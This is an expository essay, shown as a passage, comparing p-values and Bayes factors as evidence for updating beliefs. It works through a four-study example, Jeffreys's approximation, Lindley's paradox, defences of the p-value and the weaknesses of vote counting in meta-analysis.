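# P-values and Bayes Factors as Evidence for Updating Beliefs Across Many Studies

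## P-values, Bayes factors and four small studies

Researchers can compute both a p-value and a Bayes factor from the same data to help judge a hypothesis. The p-value measures how badly the data fit a single hypothesis, usually that a treatment or other factor under study has no effect. The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Most published studies report a p-value. Some statisticians and philosophers would prefer a Bayes factor, or the likelihoods used to compute it, because readers can multiply their existing odds on the two hypotheses by the Bayes factor to get new odds. They can't update their beliefs this directly with a p-value. The difference matters most when a reader has to form one opinion from several studies of the same question.

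In practice p-values dominate. Arno, Blackmore and colleagues (2026), in *p‐Values Are Not Evidence*, went through 130 ecology and environment articles from 1999, 2009 and 2019 and counted 806 frequentist test statistics, the family to which p-values belong, against 10 Bayesian ones. In medicine, Huber and Fuchs (2026), in *Bibliometric analysis of the reporting of p values*, describe p-values as a decades-old cornerstone of article summaries. Criticism has not reversed the habit. Emmert-Streib (2024), in *Trends in null hypothesis significance testing*, searched a large citation database for research articles that mention p-values, null hypotheses or statistical significance. Their yearly number grew more than twice as fast after 2016, when the American Statistical Association issued a warning about p-values, as it had before. (The search matched words, so it will have caught some articles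 that attack the tests along with those that use them.)

### One study

In a fictitious example, four research teams independently test the same treatment, and each estimates an effect of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10. The unit doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it may help to think of standard deviations of an outcome such as a symptom questionnaire score.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If the team repeated its study many times with new participants, the estimates would scatter around the true effect with a standard deviation of 0.10. The calculations below assume that the estimates follow a normal, bell-shaped curve.

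The hypothesis under test is the null hypothesis, H0, which here holds that the true effect is exactly zero. Its rival is the alternative hypothesis, H1. An alternative can name one specific effect size, such as 0.30, or it can spread its bets over a range of sizes. To see how far the estimate lies from what H0 predicts, the team divides it by its standard error. The result is the z-value:

z = 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5

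The estimate is 1.5 standard errors from zero. The p-value is the probability, if H0 were true, of a result at least this extreme. Under a normal distribution, the estimate would then fall 1.5 or more standard errors above zero about 6.7% of the time, and at least as far below zero equally often, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.13.

The p-value depends on the standard error as well as the size of the estimate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes two trials that both find a difference of 3 between treated and untreated groups. In one, the standard error is 2, which gives the same z of 1.5 and p of 0.13. In the other, the standard error is 1, and p drops to 0.003.

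A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so p = 0.13 cannot mean that the null hypothesis has a 13% chance of being true, although it is commonly misread that way. The calculation also assumes, for instance, that the team assigned patients to groups at random and that nobody picked this analysis out of several because of its p-value. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions and does not show which of them is wrong.

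Many researchers then classify each result as statistically significant or not. A result is significant if its p-value falls below a threshold, called alpha, which the researcher should fix before seeing the data. Alpha is usually 0.05, and a two-sided p-value falls below that when z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. The first team's result is therefore not significant. Whether that is a concern depends on the study's power, the probability that it gives a significant result if a stated effect is real. If the true effect is 0.15, a study with a standard error of 0.10 has a power of only about 32%, so it will miss significance about two times out of three. With the same standard error, the true effect would have to be about 0.28 to reach the 80% power that researchers often aim for.

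The p-value concerns one hypothesis. A different summary asks how well each possible effect size accounts for the result that the team actually got. This is the likelihood function: the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the effect. (With measurements on a continuous scale it is strictly a probability density, but only ratios matter below.) For a normal estimate, the likelihood of a true effect d is proportional to

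exp( −(0.15 − d)² / (2 × 0.10²) )

It peaks where d equals the estimate and falls away on both sides. Dividing the likelihood of one effect size by that of another gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under the one than under the other. Here is the ratio of several effect sizes to no effect at all:

| True effect | Likelihood ratio against zero effect |
|---|---|
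| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.87 |
| 0.10 | 2.72 |
| 0.15 | 3.08 |
| 0.20 | 2.72 |
| 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.14 |

The data are at most about 3 times as probable under any specific effect size as under zero. They are equally probable under 0.30 and under zero, because the estimate lies halfway between them, and about seven times less probable under 0.40 than under zero. The word "likelihood" can be misread in the same way as a p-value. The table's entry for 0.15 is, up to a common factor, the probability of the data if the true effect is 0.15, not the probability that the true effect is 0.15.

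### From evidence to belief

To get from the data to a belief about a hypothesis, a reader needs a belief to start from. Odds are the convenient form for it. The odds for H1 against H0 are the probability of H1 divided by the probability of H0, so a reader who gives H1 a 20% chance and H0 an 80% chance has odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, then takes a very simple form:

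posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

Prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the data, and posterior odds are the odds after. The Bayes factor, written BF10, is the probability of the data under H1 divided by their probability under H0. For the reader at 1 to 4, a Bayes factor of 8 changes the odds to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which raises the probability of H1 from 20% to about 67%. A more sceptical reader who began at 1 to 100 would move to 8 to 100, a probability of roughly 7%. The two still disagree, but the data have multiplied both readers' odds by the same number. The main attraction of publishing a Bayes factor is that readers with different starting points can each apply it to their own prior odds.

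When H1 specifies a single effect size, the Bayes factor is just a likelihood ratio. If H1 is that the effect is 0.15, the first team's Bayes factor is 3.08. Usually, though, a researcher has only a rough idea of how large any effect would be. H1 then needs an effect prior, a set of weights for the possible effect sizes, which the researcher should choose before seeing the data. The probability of the data under H1 is a weighted average of their probabilities under each effect size. Suppose H1 gives half its weight to an effect of 0.15 and half to an effect of 0.40. The Bayes factor is the average of the two likelihood ratios in the table, (3.08 + 0.14) / 2, or about 1.6. It is lower than 3.08 because the data were improbable under the larger effect. So a Bayes factor depends on the effect prior.

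The effect prior and the prior odds are easy to mix up. The effect prior is part of H1 and describes how big the effect would be if H1 were true. The prior odds describe how strongly a reader believed H1 before seeing the data.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked through a case of this kind in a 1932 paper, and Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) reconstruct it in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes 11 times out of 12. If they do, half of the offspring in a suitable cross should be "cross-overs", with the parental combination of the two genes broken up. If they lie on the same chromosome, the proportion can be anything from zero to a half, with no strong preference within that range. Haldane supposed a family of 400 seedlings with 160 cross-overs,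 compared with the 200 expected if the genes were on different chromosomes. The prior odds for "same chromosome" were 1 to 11, and Haldane calculated a posterior probability of 0.028 for "different chromosomes", which makes the posterior odds for "same chromosome" about 35 to 1. The implied Bayes factor is a little under 400. The example is unusually clean because genetics supplied both the prior odds and the prior on the proportion of cross-overs, whereas a psychologist testing a new therapy has nothing so firm to base priors on.

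According to Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, a BF10 far above 1 is evidence for H1, and a BF10 near zero is evidence for H0, that the effect is absent. A value near 1 means that the data do not favor either hypothesis much. A large p-value does not distinguish between the last two cases, because it can occur when there is no effect or when the study was too small to find one.

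*Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) includes an example in which five coin tosses all land heads. If the coin and the tossing are fair, the probability of this is 1 in 32, so the one-sided p-value is 0.031. The p-value is the same whatever the alternative to fairness, but the Bayes factor is not. Against a two-headed coin, which would be certain to land heads every time, the Bayes factor is 32. Against a slight bias towards heads in the tossing, a little over 51%, it is only about 1.2, because that hypothesis predicts almost the same thing as a fair toss. If the fifth toss had come up tails, the two-headed coin would be ruled out, while the p-value would rise only to 0.19.

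### Where the methods came from

Karl Pearson introduced the p-value in 1900, and Ronald Fisher developed and popularised it (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026, *E-values as statistical evidence*). For Fisher, a small p-value marked a conflict between the data and the null hypothesis. The 0.05 threshold dates from *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, where Fisher (1925) observed that a probability of 1 in 20 corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations, "or nearly 2", and called it "convenient" to take this as the limit for significance. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Jerzy Neyman and Karl's son Egon Pearson (1933) doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence about the truth of a particular hypothesis. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep mistakes rare in the long run. They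 compared rejecting a true hypothesis to convicting an innocent defendant, and accepting a false one to acquitting a guilty defendant, and left the balance between the two mistakes to the investigator. The concept of power comes from their theory, which, unlike Fisher's, needs explicit alternative hypotheses because the probability of the second mistake depends on what is true if H0 is false.

Textbook practice now combines Fisher's approach to testing with Neyman and Pearson's. A typical article takes its alpha and power calculation from Neyman and Pearson, then reads the size of the p-value as strength of evidence, as Fisher did. *Null hypothesis significance tests* (2014) calls this a mix-up of two different theories and blames it for much of the confusion over what a p-value means.

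Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, took a third route. In *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1935) complained that the usual procedure declares a difference significant when it exceeds a "rather arbitrary multiple of the standard error". He gave the null hypothesis and its rival a probability of one half each, spread the rival's half over a range of possible differences, and calculated the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities given the data. Because the starting probabilities were equal, that ratio is the Bayes factor. Jeffreys had developed the underlying ideas with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch around 1920, and Etz and Wagenmakers suggest that Haldane's paper may have prompted him to turn them into a concrete test. Alan Turing, who used likelihood ratios against the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, called the ratio the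 "factor", and the statistician I. J. Good, who had been Turing's assistant, later named it the "Bayes factor".

In *Further significance tests*, Jeffreys (1936) called the prior probability of one half a "practical working rule" that a reader with other information could replace. He added that when information arrives in successive batches, multiplying the values from the separate investigations gives its total effect on the probability of the null hypothesis.

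### Four studies

Each of the four teams has an estimate of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10, which gives a z of 1.5 and a two-sided p of about 0.13. A reader who began at even odds between an effect and no effect sees all four reports. What should that reader now believe?

None of the four results is significant, and many readers would conclude that the treatment probably does nothing. Greenland and colleagues list this inference among the worst errors in interpreting several studies. Averaging the estimates suggests that the treatment does have an effect. If all four teams measured the same true effect, the average is still 0.15 but its standard error shrinks to 0.05, so z is 3 and p is about 0.003.

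A reader cannot update prior odds by multiplying them by these p-values. The reader can use likelihood ratios instead, but only after specifying H1. If H1 is an effect of exactly 0.15, each study contributes a factor of 3.08. The four together give about 90, which moves the reader from even odds to 90 to 1 in favour of an effect. This H1 is favourable to an effect because it matches the estimates exactly. If H1 is an effect of 0.30, each study contributes a factor of 1 and the reader's odds do not change.

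The conclusion can reverse if every team reports a Bayes factor with a vague alternative. If H1 puts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on effects in both directions, which is very wide next to an estimate of 0.15, each team reports a Bayes factor of about 0.30, mild evidence for H0. A reader who takes Jeffreys's second remark literally and multiplies the four numbers gets roughly 120 to 1 against an effect, from the same data that led another reader to 90 to 1 in favour of one. Multiplying them is a mistake because the first study should change H1's distribution over effect sizes before the second Bayes factor is calculated. A reader who has only the four published Bayes factors could easily make this mistake.

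## How far a single p-value should move a belief

A p-value of 0.05 means that, if H0 were true, a result at least as extreme would occur 5% of the time. Updating the odds between H0 and H1 also requires the probability of the result under H1, which the p-value leaves out. Any conversion of a p-value into a Bayes factor therefore has to assume an alternative. Depending on that alternative, and on how much of the result the reader uses, the Bayes factor for p = 0.05 can be 10 to 1 in favour of an effect or 15 to 1 against it.

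### When the report gives only "significant"

Many abstracts state that a result was significant and stop there. If H0 is true, a study gives a significant result with probability alpha. If H1 is true, it does so with a probability equal to its power. The likelihood ratio for the bare word "significant" is one divided by the other:

power / alpha

The same reasoning for "not significant" gives

(1 − power) / (1 − alpha)

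With alpha at 0.05, the two reports multiply a reader's odds for H1 by these factors:

| Power | "Significant" | "Not significant" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 6.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 0.21 |

At 80% power a non-significant result is fairly informative, because it favours H0 by nearly 5 to 1. At 32% power, which is what each of the four teams has if the true effect is 0.15, it should hardly change a belief.

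Learning only that a result is significant at the 0.05 level can multiply the odds of a real effect by at most 20, because power cannot exceed 1. *Likelihood Ratios from Statistically Significant Studies* (2014), a blog post, describes its author's past mistake of treating any result at p = 0.05 as shifting the odds by 20 to 1. That would be right only for a study certain to detect the effect, and only for a reader who knew just that the result was significant.

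Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, call power divided by alpha the rejection ratio and want researchers to report it when they describe a study's design. They calculate it for a one-sided test of a 0.21 standard deviation difference between two groups. With 20 participants per group, the power is 0.16 and the ratio only 3.3, so even a significant result would be weak evidence of a difference. The ratio reaches 16 at 280 participants per group.

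Researchers can also start from the odds they want and solve for alpha. In 2007 a British consortium searching the genome for variants linked to disease put the prior odds for any one variant at about 1 to 100,000. It assumed a power of one half and wanted odds of 10 to 1 before claiming a discovery. This required a rejection ratio of a million, and therefore an alpha of 0.0000005. The consortium reported 21 associations by this standard, and Bayarri and colleagues write that virtually all of them have since replicated.

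However, reporting only whether a result was significant discards information, and sometimes this changes the direction of the update. Suppose H1 is an effect of 0.28, which each of the four teams had 80% power to detect. A reader told only that the first team's result was "not significant" would cut the odds for H1 to about a fifth of their previous value. But the team's estimate was 0.15, slightly closer to 0.28 than to zero, so the data are about 1.3 times as probable under H1 as under H0. The phrase "not significant" groups this estimate with estimates of zero and below. Judging a literature by counting its significant results ignores how large each study's estimate was.

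### A result at exactly p = 0.05

The loss goes in the other direction when a result is barely significant. The table shows how much evidence a two-sided p-value of exactly 0.05 provides under several assumptions.

| What the reader knows or assumes | Bayes factor for H1 |
|---|---|
| Only that the result was significant, with a power of one half | 10 |
| H1 is the single effect size that fits the result best | 6.8 |
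| H1 is that effect size or its mirror image below zero, equally weighted | 3.4 |
| H1 is the most favourable in a broad class of alternatives | 2.46 |
| H1 is a wide normal distribution, sample size 100 | 0.67 (1.5 for H0) |
| H1 is a wide normal distribution, sample size 10,000 | 0.07 (15 for H0) |

The factors of 10 and 6.8 come from the same H1, a true effect 1.96 standard errors from zero. A study has a power of one half against this effect because its estimates fall on either side of the significance threshold equally often. A result at exactly p = 0.05 also lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, so this H1 fits it perfectly and gives a likelihood ratio of exp(1.96² / 2), or about 6.8, the highest that any alternative can give. The factor of 10 is higher because "significant" covers every result with p = 0.05 or below, so a reader who uses it counts stronger results that the study could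 have obtained but did not.

The gap between the evidence from "significant" and the evidence from p = 0.05 widens as power rises. If H1 is an effect that the study had 80% power to detect, "significant" gives a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of H1, but p = 0.05 gives only 4.8. At 99% power, "significant" gives almost 20, while p = 0.05 favours H0 by about 2 to 1, because an effect that large would usually have produced a much smaller p-value.

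For a fixed effect size, the sample size also affects how far a p-value should move a belief. Suppose H1 is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in a single group, and a one-sided test gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. Under H0, a p-value in this range occurs 1% of the time at any sample size. Under H1, it occurs about 4% of the time with 50 participants, so the result favours H1 by about 4 to 1. With 500 participants, it occurs only about 0.09% of the time under H1, so the same result favours H0 by roughly 11 to 1.

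Bayarri and colleagues discuss a trial in Thailand that assigned 16,395 people to an HIV vaccine or a placebo. In the vaccine group, 51 people became infected, compared with 74 in the placebo group, giving a z-value of 2.06. The trial had a power of 0.45 at a one-sided alpha of 0.05, so its rejection ratio was 9. Using the actual z-value and an effect prior based on the trial team's own planning, the Bayes factor is 4. The most favourable point alternative gives 8.35, so no alternative can give a Bayes factor of 9.

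A result can also be much stronger evidence than the label "significant" suggests. In an experiment by Benjamin, Choi and Strickland, Asian-American students who had answered questions about their family background chose to wait for a larger payment 87% of the time, against 74% in a control group. Bayarri and colleagues put the experiment's power at 0.19, so knowing only that the result was significant at the 0.05 level multiplies the odds of a real effect by 3.8. But p was 0.001, and a p-value that small can multiply those odds by up to about 53.

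The figure of 53 comes from a formula that needs only the p-value. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, derived it by treating the p-value itself as the data. If H0 is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally probable, so its probability density is 1 throughout. If H1 is true, small p-values should be more common. A simple family of curves with this property is

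f(p) = ξ × p^(ξ − 1), with ξ between 0 and 1

The smaller ξ is, the more the curve piles up near zero. To give H1 its best chance, choose the ξ that makes the observed p-value most probable, which works out as −1 / ln p. Putting that back into the curve gives the largest possible Bayes factor for H1:

1 / (−e × p × ln p)

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The formula holds for p-values below about 0.37. At p = 0.05 it gives 2.46, at p = 0.01 about 8 and at p = 0.005 about 14. For the first of the four teams, with p = 0.13, it gives 1.4.

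The 2.46 bound is far below 6.8 because reaching 6.8 requires H1 to name exactly the effect that the study went on to find. If H1 doesn't specify a direction, it has to split its weight between an effect above zero and one below, so only half the weight is on the observed effect and the maximum falls to 3.4. If H1 also has to treat small effects as at least as probable as large ones, which is usually sensible for a treatment nobody has tested, the maximum is 2.45. This is almost exactly the value from Sellke and colleagues' formula, though they derived it without mentioning effect sizes. If H1 has to be a normal distribution centred on zero, the maximum is 2.1. *What's the evidence?* (Held, 2017) shows that this last bound and the −e p ln p formula are two cases of a single expression, the first for a test of one quantity and the second for a test of two quantities at once.

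Readers can see the problem without accepting Bayesian reasoning. Sellke and colleagues imagine a long series of trials of experimental drugs in which half the drugs do nothing. Among the trials with p-values very close to 0.05, at least 23% will be of useless drugs, whatever the size of the effects in the others, and typically the proportion will be near 50%. For p-values close to 0.01, the figures are 7% and 15%. Anyone can check these proportions by simulation. Counting all trials with p below 0.05, including those with tiny p-values, lowers the 23% minimum to about 5%. Sellke and colleagues call it "an egregious mistake" to replace p = 0.049 with the statement that p is below 0.05.

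All of these bounds are best cases for H1, so they can show that a result is weak but not that it is strong. A p-value of 0.05 cannot justify more than about 2.5 to 1 without an unusual alternative, while a p-value of 0.001 could justify 53 to 1 or much less. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is biased against H0 and recommend it mainly for checking a model when a researcher has no particular alternative in mind.

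### Jeffreys's approximation

To calculate a Bayes factor rather than an upper limit on it, a reader has to choose a prior for the effect. Jeffreys worked out in the 1930s that for a wide prior, the Bayes factor depends on little more than the p-value and the sample size. Suppose that under H1 the effect has a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ equal to that of a single observation. Statisticians call this a unit-information prior because it carries about as much information as one observation. With n observations, the standard error is σ / √n.

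Under H0, the estimates cluster around zero with that standard error. The probability density at an estimate z standard errors from zero is therefore proportional to

(√n / σ) × exp(−z² / 2)

Under H1, the estimate could fall almost anywhere in a range about as wide as σ. When n is large, chance error adds little to this spread, and the density at an estimate near zero is proportional to 1 / σ. Dividing the first density by the second gives the Bayes factor for H0 against H1, which is written BF01 and is just 1 / BF10:

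BF01 ≈ √n × exp(−z² / 2)

For p-values up to 0.10, the exponential term happens to be close to 3 times p, so the formula reduces to

BF01 ≈ 3 × p × √n

With p = 0.05 and n = 100, the shortcut 3p√n gives 3 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, slightly in favour of no effect. With n = 10,000 it gives 15. At p = 0.05, the evidence is evenly balanced at about 45 observations. The shortcut needs adjusting for larger p-values, and Bayesian Spectacles' *From p-values to Bayes Factors with 3p√n*, a blog summary of the preprint in which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers proposed the rule, gives √(p × n) for those between 0.10 and 0.50.

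The four studies fit this case. If effects are measured in standard deviations of one observation, a standard error of 0.10 corresponds to n = 100. The shortcut then gives a Bayes factor of √(0.13 × 100), or about 3.6, in favour of H0. The exact calculation with the same prior gives 3.3, which is the inverse of the 0.30 that each team would report with a vague alternative.

In July 2026, Aust and colleagues compared Jeffreys's approximation with a Bayes factor that psychologists often use by default, using 704 published t-tests, the standard test for comparing averages. Jeffreys thought that an error smaller than a factor of 3 would seldom matter, and the approximation missed by more than that only in very small samples. In another 39 published comparisons, each of two proportions, the p-values alone had no clear relationship with the Bayes factors, but p-values combined with sample size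 tracked the Bayes factors closely.

This does not show that the default Bayes factors are the right ones, only that a reader can reproduce them from a p-value and a sample size. The approximation has several conditions:

- The estimate must have a roughly normal distribution.
- The effect prior must be smooth, and wide compared with the standard error, which rules out most cases in which researchers have good prior information about the size of the effect.
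- Any other unknown quantities in the model must have vague priors or be unrelated to the effect.
- The p-value must not include a correction for multiple tests.
- n must be the effective sample size. In a comparison of two equal groups this is half the number of people in each group, so a trial with 100 patients per group has an n of 50.

Within those limits, the approximation shows a weakness in textbook labels for p-values, such as "strong evidence" for anything between 0.01 and 0.001, which do not account for sample size. Aust and colleagues find that these labels match those for Bayes factors only when n is about 8. A p-value of 0.01 favours an effect by 3.65 to 1 at n = 50, but favours no effect by 3.63 to 1 at n = 10,000. Large p-values can also be more informative than many researchers assume. In a sample of several hundred, p above 0.10 can be strong evidence for H0, although the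 Bayes factor in its favour can never exceed about √n. *Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* (2025) extends the method to other tests and applies it to 71,126 findings from clinical trials.

A reader who doubts the wide prior can report a range of Bayes factors. At p = 0.05 and n = 100, the range is from 1.5 in favour of H0, with Jeffreys's prior, to 2.1 in favour of H1, with the normal prior that best fits the result. Either value should change a belief only slightly.

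### Lindley's paradox

In Jeffreys's formula, if z stays at 1.96 while n grows, the exponential term does not change but √n rises without limit. So a result can be significant at the 5% level, or any other fixed level, and still provide arbitrarily strong evidence for H0 if the sample is large enough.

Dennis Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) made this famous by showing that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the probability of the null hypothesis (H0), given the same result, is 95%. With the prior used above and p = 0.05, a reader who starts at even odds reaches a 95% probability for H0 when n is a little under 17,000. A reader who starts by giving H0 only a 10% chance needs about 1.4 million observations.

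The size of the estimate explains how this can happen. With n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.01 standard deviations, and an estimate with p = 0.05 is about 0.02. Under H0, 95% of estimates will fall within 0.02 of zero. Under the wide H1, effects that small have a probability of less than 2%. An estimate of 0.02 is therefore a little surprising under H0 but much more surprising under H1, which gives most of its probability to larger effects. With n = 100, p = 0.05 corresponds to an estimate of about 0.2, which is not surprising under H1.

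Lindley credited Jeffreys with discovering the conflict but thought that Jeffreys had played down the differences between his tests and Fisher's. Wagenmakers and Ly traced the point through 16 articles and two books that Jeffreys published between 1935 and 1957, and they disagree with Lindley. On their reading, Jeffreys thought any reasonable measure of evidence would produce the conflict.

If we accept the Bayesian calculation, the threshold for z has to rise with sample size. Setting BF01 to 1 in Jeffreys's formula gives a break-even z of √(ln n), which is about 2.1 for n = 100 and 3.0 (a p-value of about 0.002) for n = 10,000. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) derives the same growth rate from a general theorem about the threshold that minimises risk, and concludes that the paradox is not a defect in either school of statistics.

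One of the three main ways to resist Lindley's conclusion is to object to the prior. As M. S. Bartlett pointed out in the same year as Lindley's paper, the factor in front of √n depends on how widely the prior under H1 is spread. A narrower prior therefore delays the reversal but does not prevent it. According to *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013), the Bayes factor for H0 goes to infinity for almost any prior, as long as the prior stays fixed while n increases.

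Another option is to let the prior depend on the sample size. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that represent complete indifference to sample size, and with those priors the Bayes factor no longer changes with n. This has some appeal because a team that recruits 10,000 patients is probably looking for a small effect, and H1 could reflect that. But a reader with definite expectations in real units, for instance that a drug lowers blood pressure by a few points, cannot hold a different prior for each trial size.

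The objection that matters most in practice concerns H0. Few treatments have an effect of exactly zero, and a test of zero normally stands in for a test of whether the effect is too small to matter. Sellke and colleagues report that this works well only if the negligible effects are smaller than about a quarter of a standard error, which at n = 10,000 means below 0.0025 standard deviations. If a researcher would also call an effect of 0.02 standard deviations negligible, testing for exactly zero is the wrong analysis, whichever statistic it produces.

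Replacing exact zero with a narrow range doesn't remove the conflict, though. Wagenmakers and Ly argue that the paradox needs only an H0 that is more concentrated around zero than H1. In that case, if the p-value is held constant as the sample grows, the Bayes factor for H0 levels off instead of rising forever, but at a value above 1, however small the p-value.

### In defence of the p-value

The simplest reply to Lindley is that the two methods calculate different things. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls this a trivial resolution, since nobody had a reason to expect the numbers to agree. Neyman and Pearson's theory guarantees that a researcher who always tests at an alpha of 0.05 will reject true null hypotheses at most 5% of the time, whatever anyone believed beforehand. A regulator who approves hundreds of drugs may care more about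 that error rate than about the odds for any one drug.

Neyman and Pearson's theory doesn't require the same alpha for every sample size either. Suppose the smallest effect of interest is 0.05 standard deviations and n is 10,000. A z threshold of 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and only about a 0.1% chance of missing the effect, which is a strange balance unless false alarms do little harm. Raising the threshold to 2.5 changes these to about 1.2% and 0.6%. Since the theory leaves this balance to the investigator, much of the paradox is an objection to the habit of using 0.05 everywhere and then reading the result as a strength of evidence.

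The p-value's defenders can also point out that it does not depend on a prior. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) shows that changing only the scale of the effect prior can move a Bayes factor from one side of 1 to the other, so that two analysts with the same data report support for opposite hypotheses. In the table for p = 0.05, the entries that use the exact p-value also vary, from 6.8 for an effect to 15 against. Frequentists with the same data all get the same p-value, provided that they agree on the test and on how the team planned to collect the data. But the two analysts disagree because they compare H0 with different alternatives, one of which fits the data better than the other. The p-value avoids this disagreement because it involves no alternative, which is also why a reader cannot tell from it how far to move a belief.

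The conflict largely disappears when a reader is sure that the effect is not exactly zero and wants to know only its direction. Aust and colleagues note that, with a prior symmetric around zero, the one-sided p-value then approximately equals the posterior probability that the effect has the opposite sign. The agreement is good when the prior is wide. The first team's one-sided p-value is 0.067, so such a reader would put the chance that the treatment does harm at about 7%. The same result favours H0 by 3.3 to 1 when a point null competes with a wide alternative. Whether the p-value exaggerates the evidence therefore depends heavily on whether an effect of exactly zero is a serious possibility. Bayarri and colleagues suggest that zero effect is a serious possibility when doctors add steroids to a standard chemotherapy, because the steroids might do nothing to the cancer, but not when they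 compare chemotherapy with a new radiation treatment.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends error statistics on other grounds. On her account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have turned out worse for the claim if it were false. For the claim that an effect is larger than some value, the severity is the probability of an estimate no higher than the observed one if the effect were only that value. Two studies with the same p-value can therefore give very different severities. If both have p = 0.05 and the claim is that the effect exceeds 0.05 standard deviations, a study with n = 100 has an estimate of about 0.2 and a severity of 0.93, while a study with n = 10,000 has an estimate of about 0.02 and a severity of about 0.001. Calculating severity requires no prior. It doesn't give a reader new odds, and Mayo does not intend it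 to. Her severity values equal the posterior probabilities that a flat prior would give, but she interprets them as measures of how well the test has probed the claim.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland proposes converting p-values to surprise values, or s-values. The s-value is −log₂(p), measured in bits, and it equals the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. A p-value of 0.05 is about 4.3 bits, only a little more surprising than four heads in a row. The first team's 0.13 is about 2.9 bits, or roughly three heads. People have a feel for how unremarkable three heads are, and they are unlikely to mistake 2.9 for the probability of a hypothesis. Like the p-value, however, the s-value takes no account of rival explanations.

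The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that the practical alternative to misusing p-values is using them correctly. He objects when statisticians tell researchers what they "really" want to know, because limiting error rates is a legitimate goal and p-values serve it. He also thinks that many complaints about p-values concern poor training and badly chosen hypotheses, which a new statistic would not fix. He recommends remedies such as the equivalence test, which uses a p-value to test whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. If the first team considers 0.30 the smallest effect that matters, its estimate is 1.5 standard errors below that, and the one-sided p-value is 0.067. The team can reject neither zero nor 0.30. Reporting both tests would stop readers from concluding that the treatment does nothing. Those who want odds would still have to specify what effect they had expected.

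## Combining significance tests from several studies

Each of the four reports of p = 0.13 should hardly change a reader's belief on its own. Reviewers have several standard ways of combining such results, which differ mainly in how much information they keep from each study. The crudest keeps only whether the result was significant. Others keep the p-value, the p-value and the direction of the effect, or the estimate and its standard error. Depending on the method, a reviewer will find either no sign of an effect in the same four studies or fairly strong evidence for one.

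### Vote counting

Becker (2007), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, describes vote counting, in which a reviewer sorts studies by whether they significantly support a hypothesis, significantly contradict it or are not significant. The category with the most studies, or with more than a set proportion of them, determines the conclusion. In the example, all four studies are not significant, so the reviewer concludes that the treatment has no effect.

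In 1980 Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin proved that adding studies can make the conclusions of a vote count worse. Suppose that independent studies all estimate the same true effect with the same power, and that the reviewer accepts the effect if more than half of them are significant. Each study's probability of being significant equals its power, so the proportion of significant results approaches that power as studies are added. Each of the four teams has a power of 0.32 if the true effect is 0.15. With many such studies, the chance that more than half are significant shrinks towards zero. The table compares this chance with the chance that a pooled average of the same estimates is significant.

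| Number of studies | Chance that more than half are significant | Chance that the pooled average is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 4 | 10% | 85% |
| 10 | 7% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

Lowering the threshold to one third would not help here, because a power of 0.32 is still just below it. Vote counting gives the right answer in the long run only if power is above the threshold, and in psychology it often isn't. In *What Meta-Analyses Reveal about the Replicability of Psychological Research*, Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos (2017) surveyed 12,065 estimated effects from 200 meta-analyses. They estimated typical power at about 36% and found that only about 8% of studies reached the conventional 80%.

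A majority is also a strange standard for evidence against the null hypothesis. If the true effect were zero in all four studies, each would have a 5% chance of being significant, and the chance of two or more being significant would be only 1.4%. Two significant results out of four are therefore fairly strong evidence of an effect in at least one study, but a reviewer who requires a majority would count them as a tie.

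Accepting any single significant result is the opposite mistake. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticise a review of whether people who better understand what is going on around them perform tasks better. The reviewer gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations was significant. If there were no real relationship, a paper reporting three independent correlations would get full marks about 14% of the time, and one reporting ten about 40% of the time.

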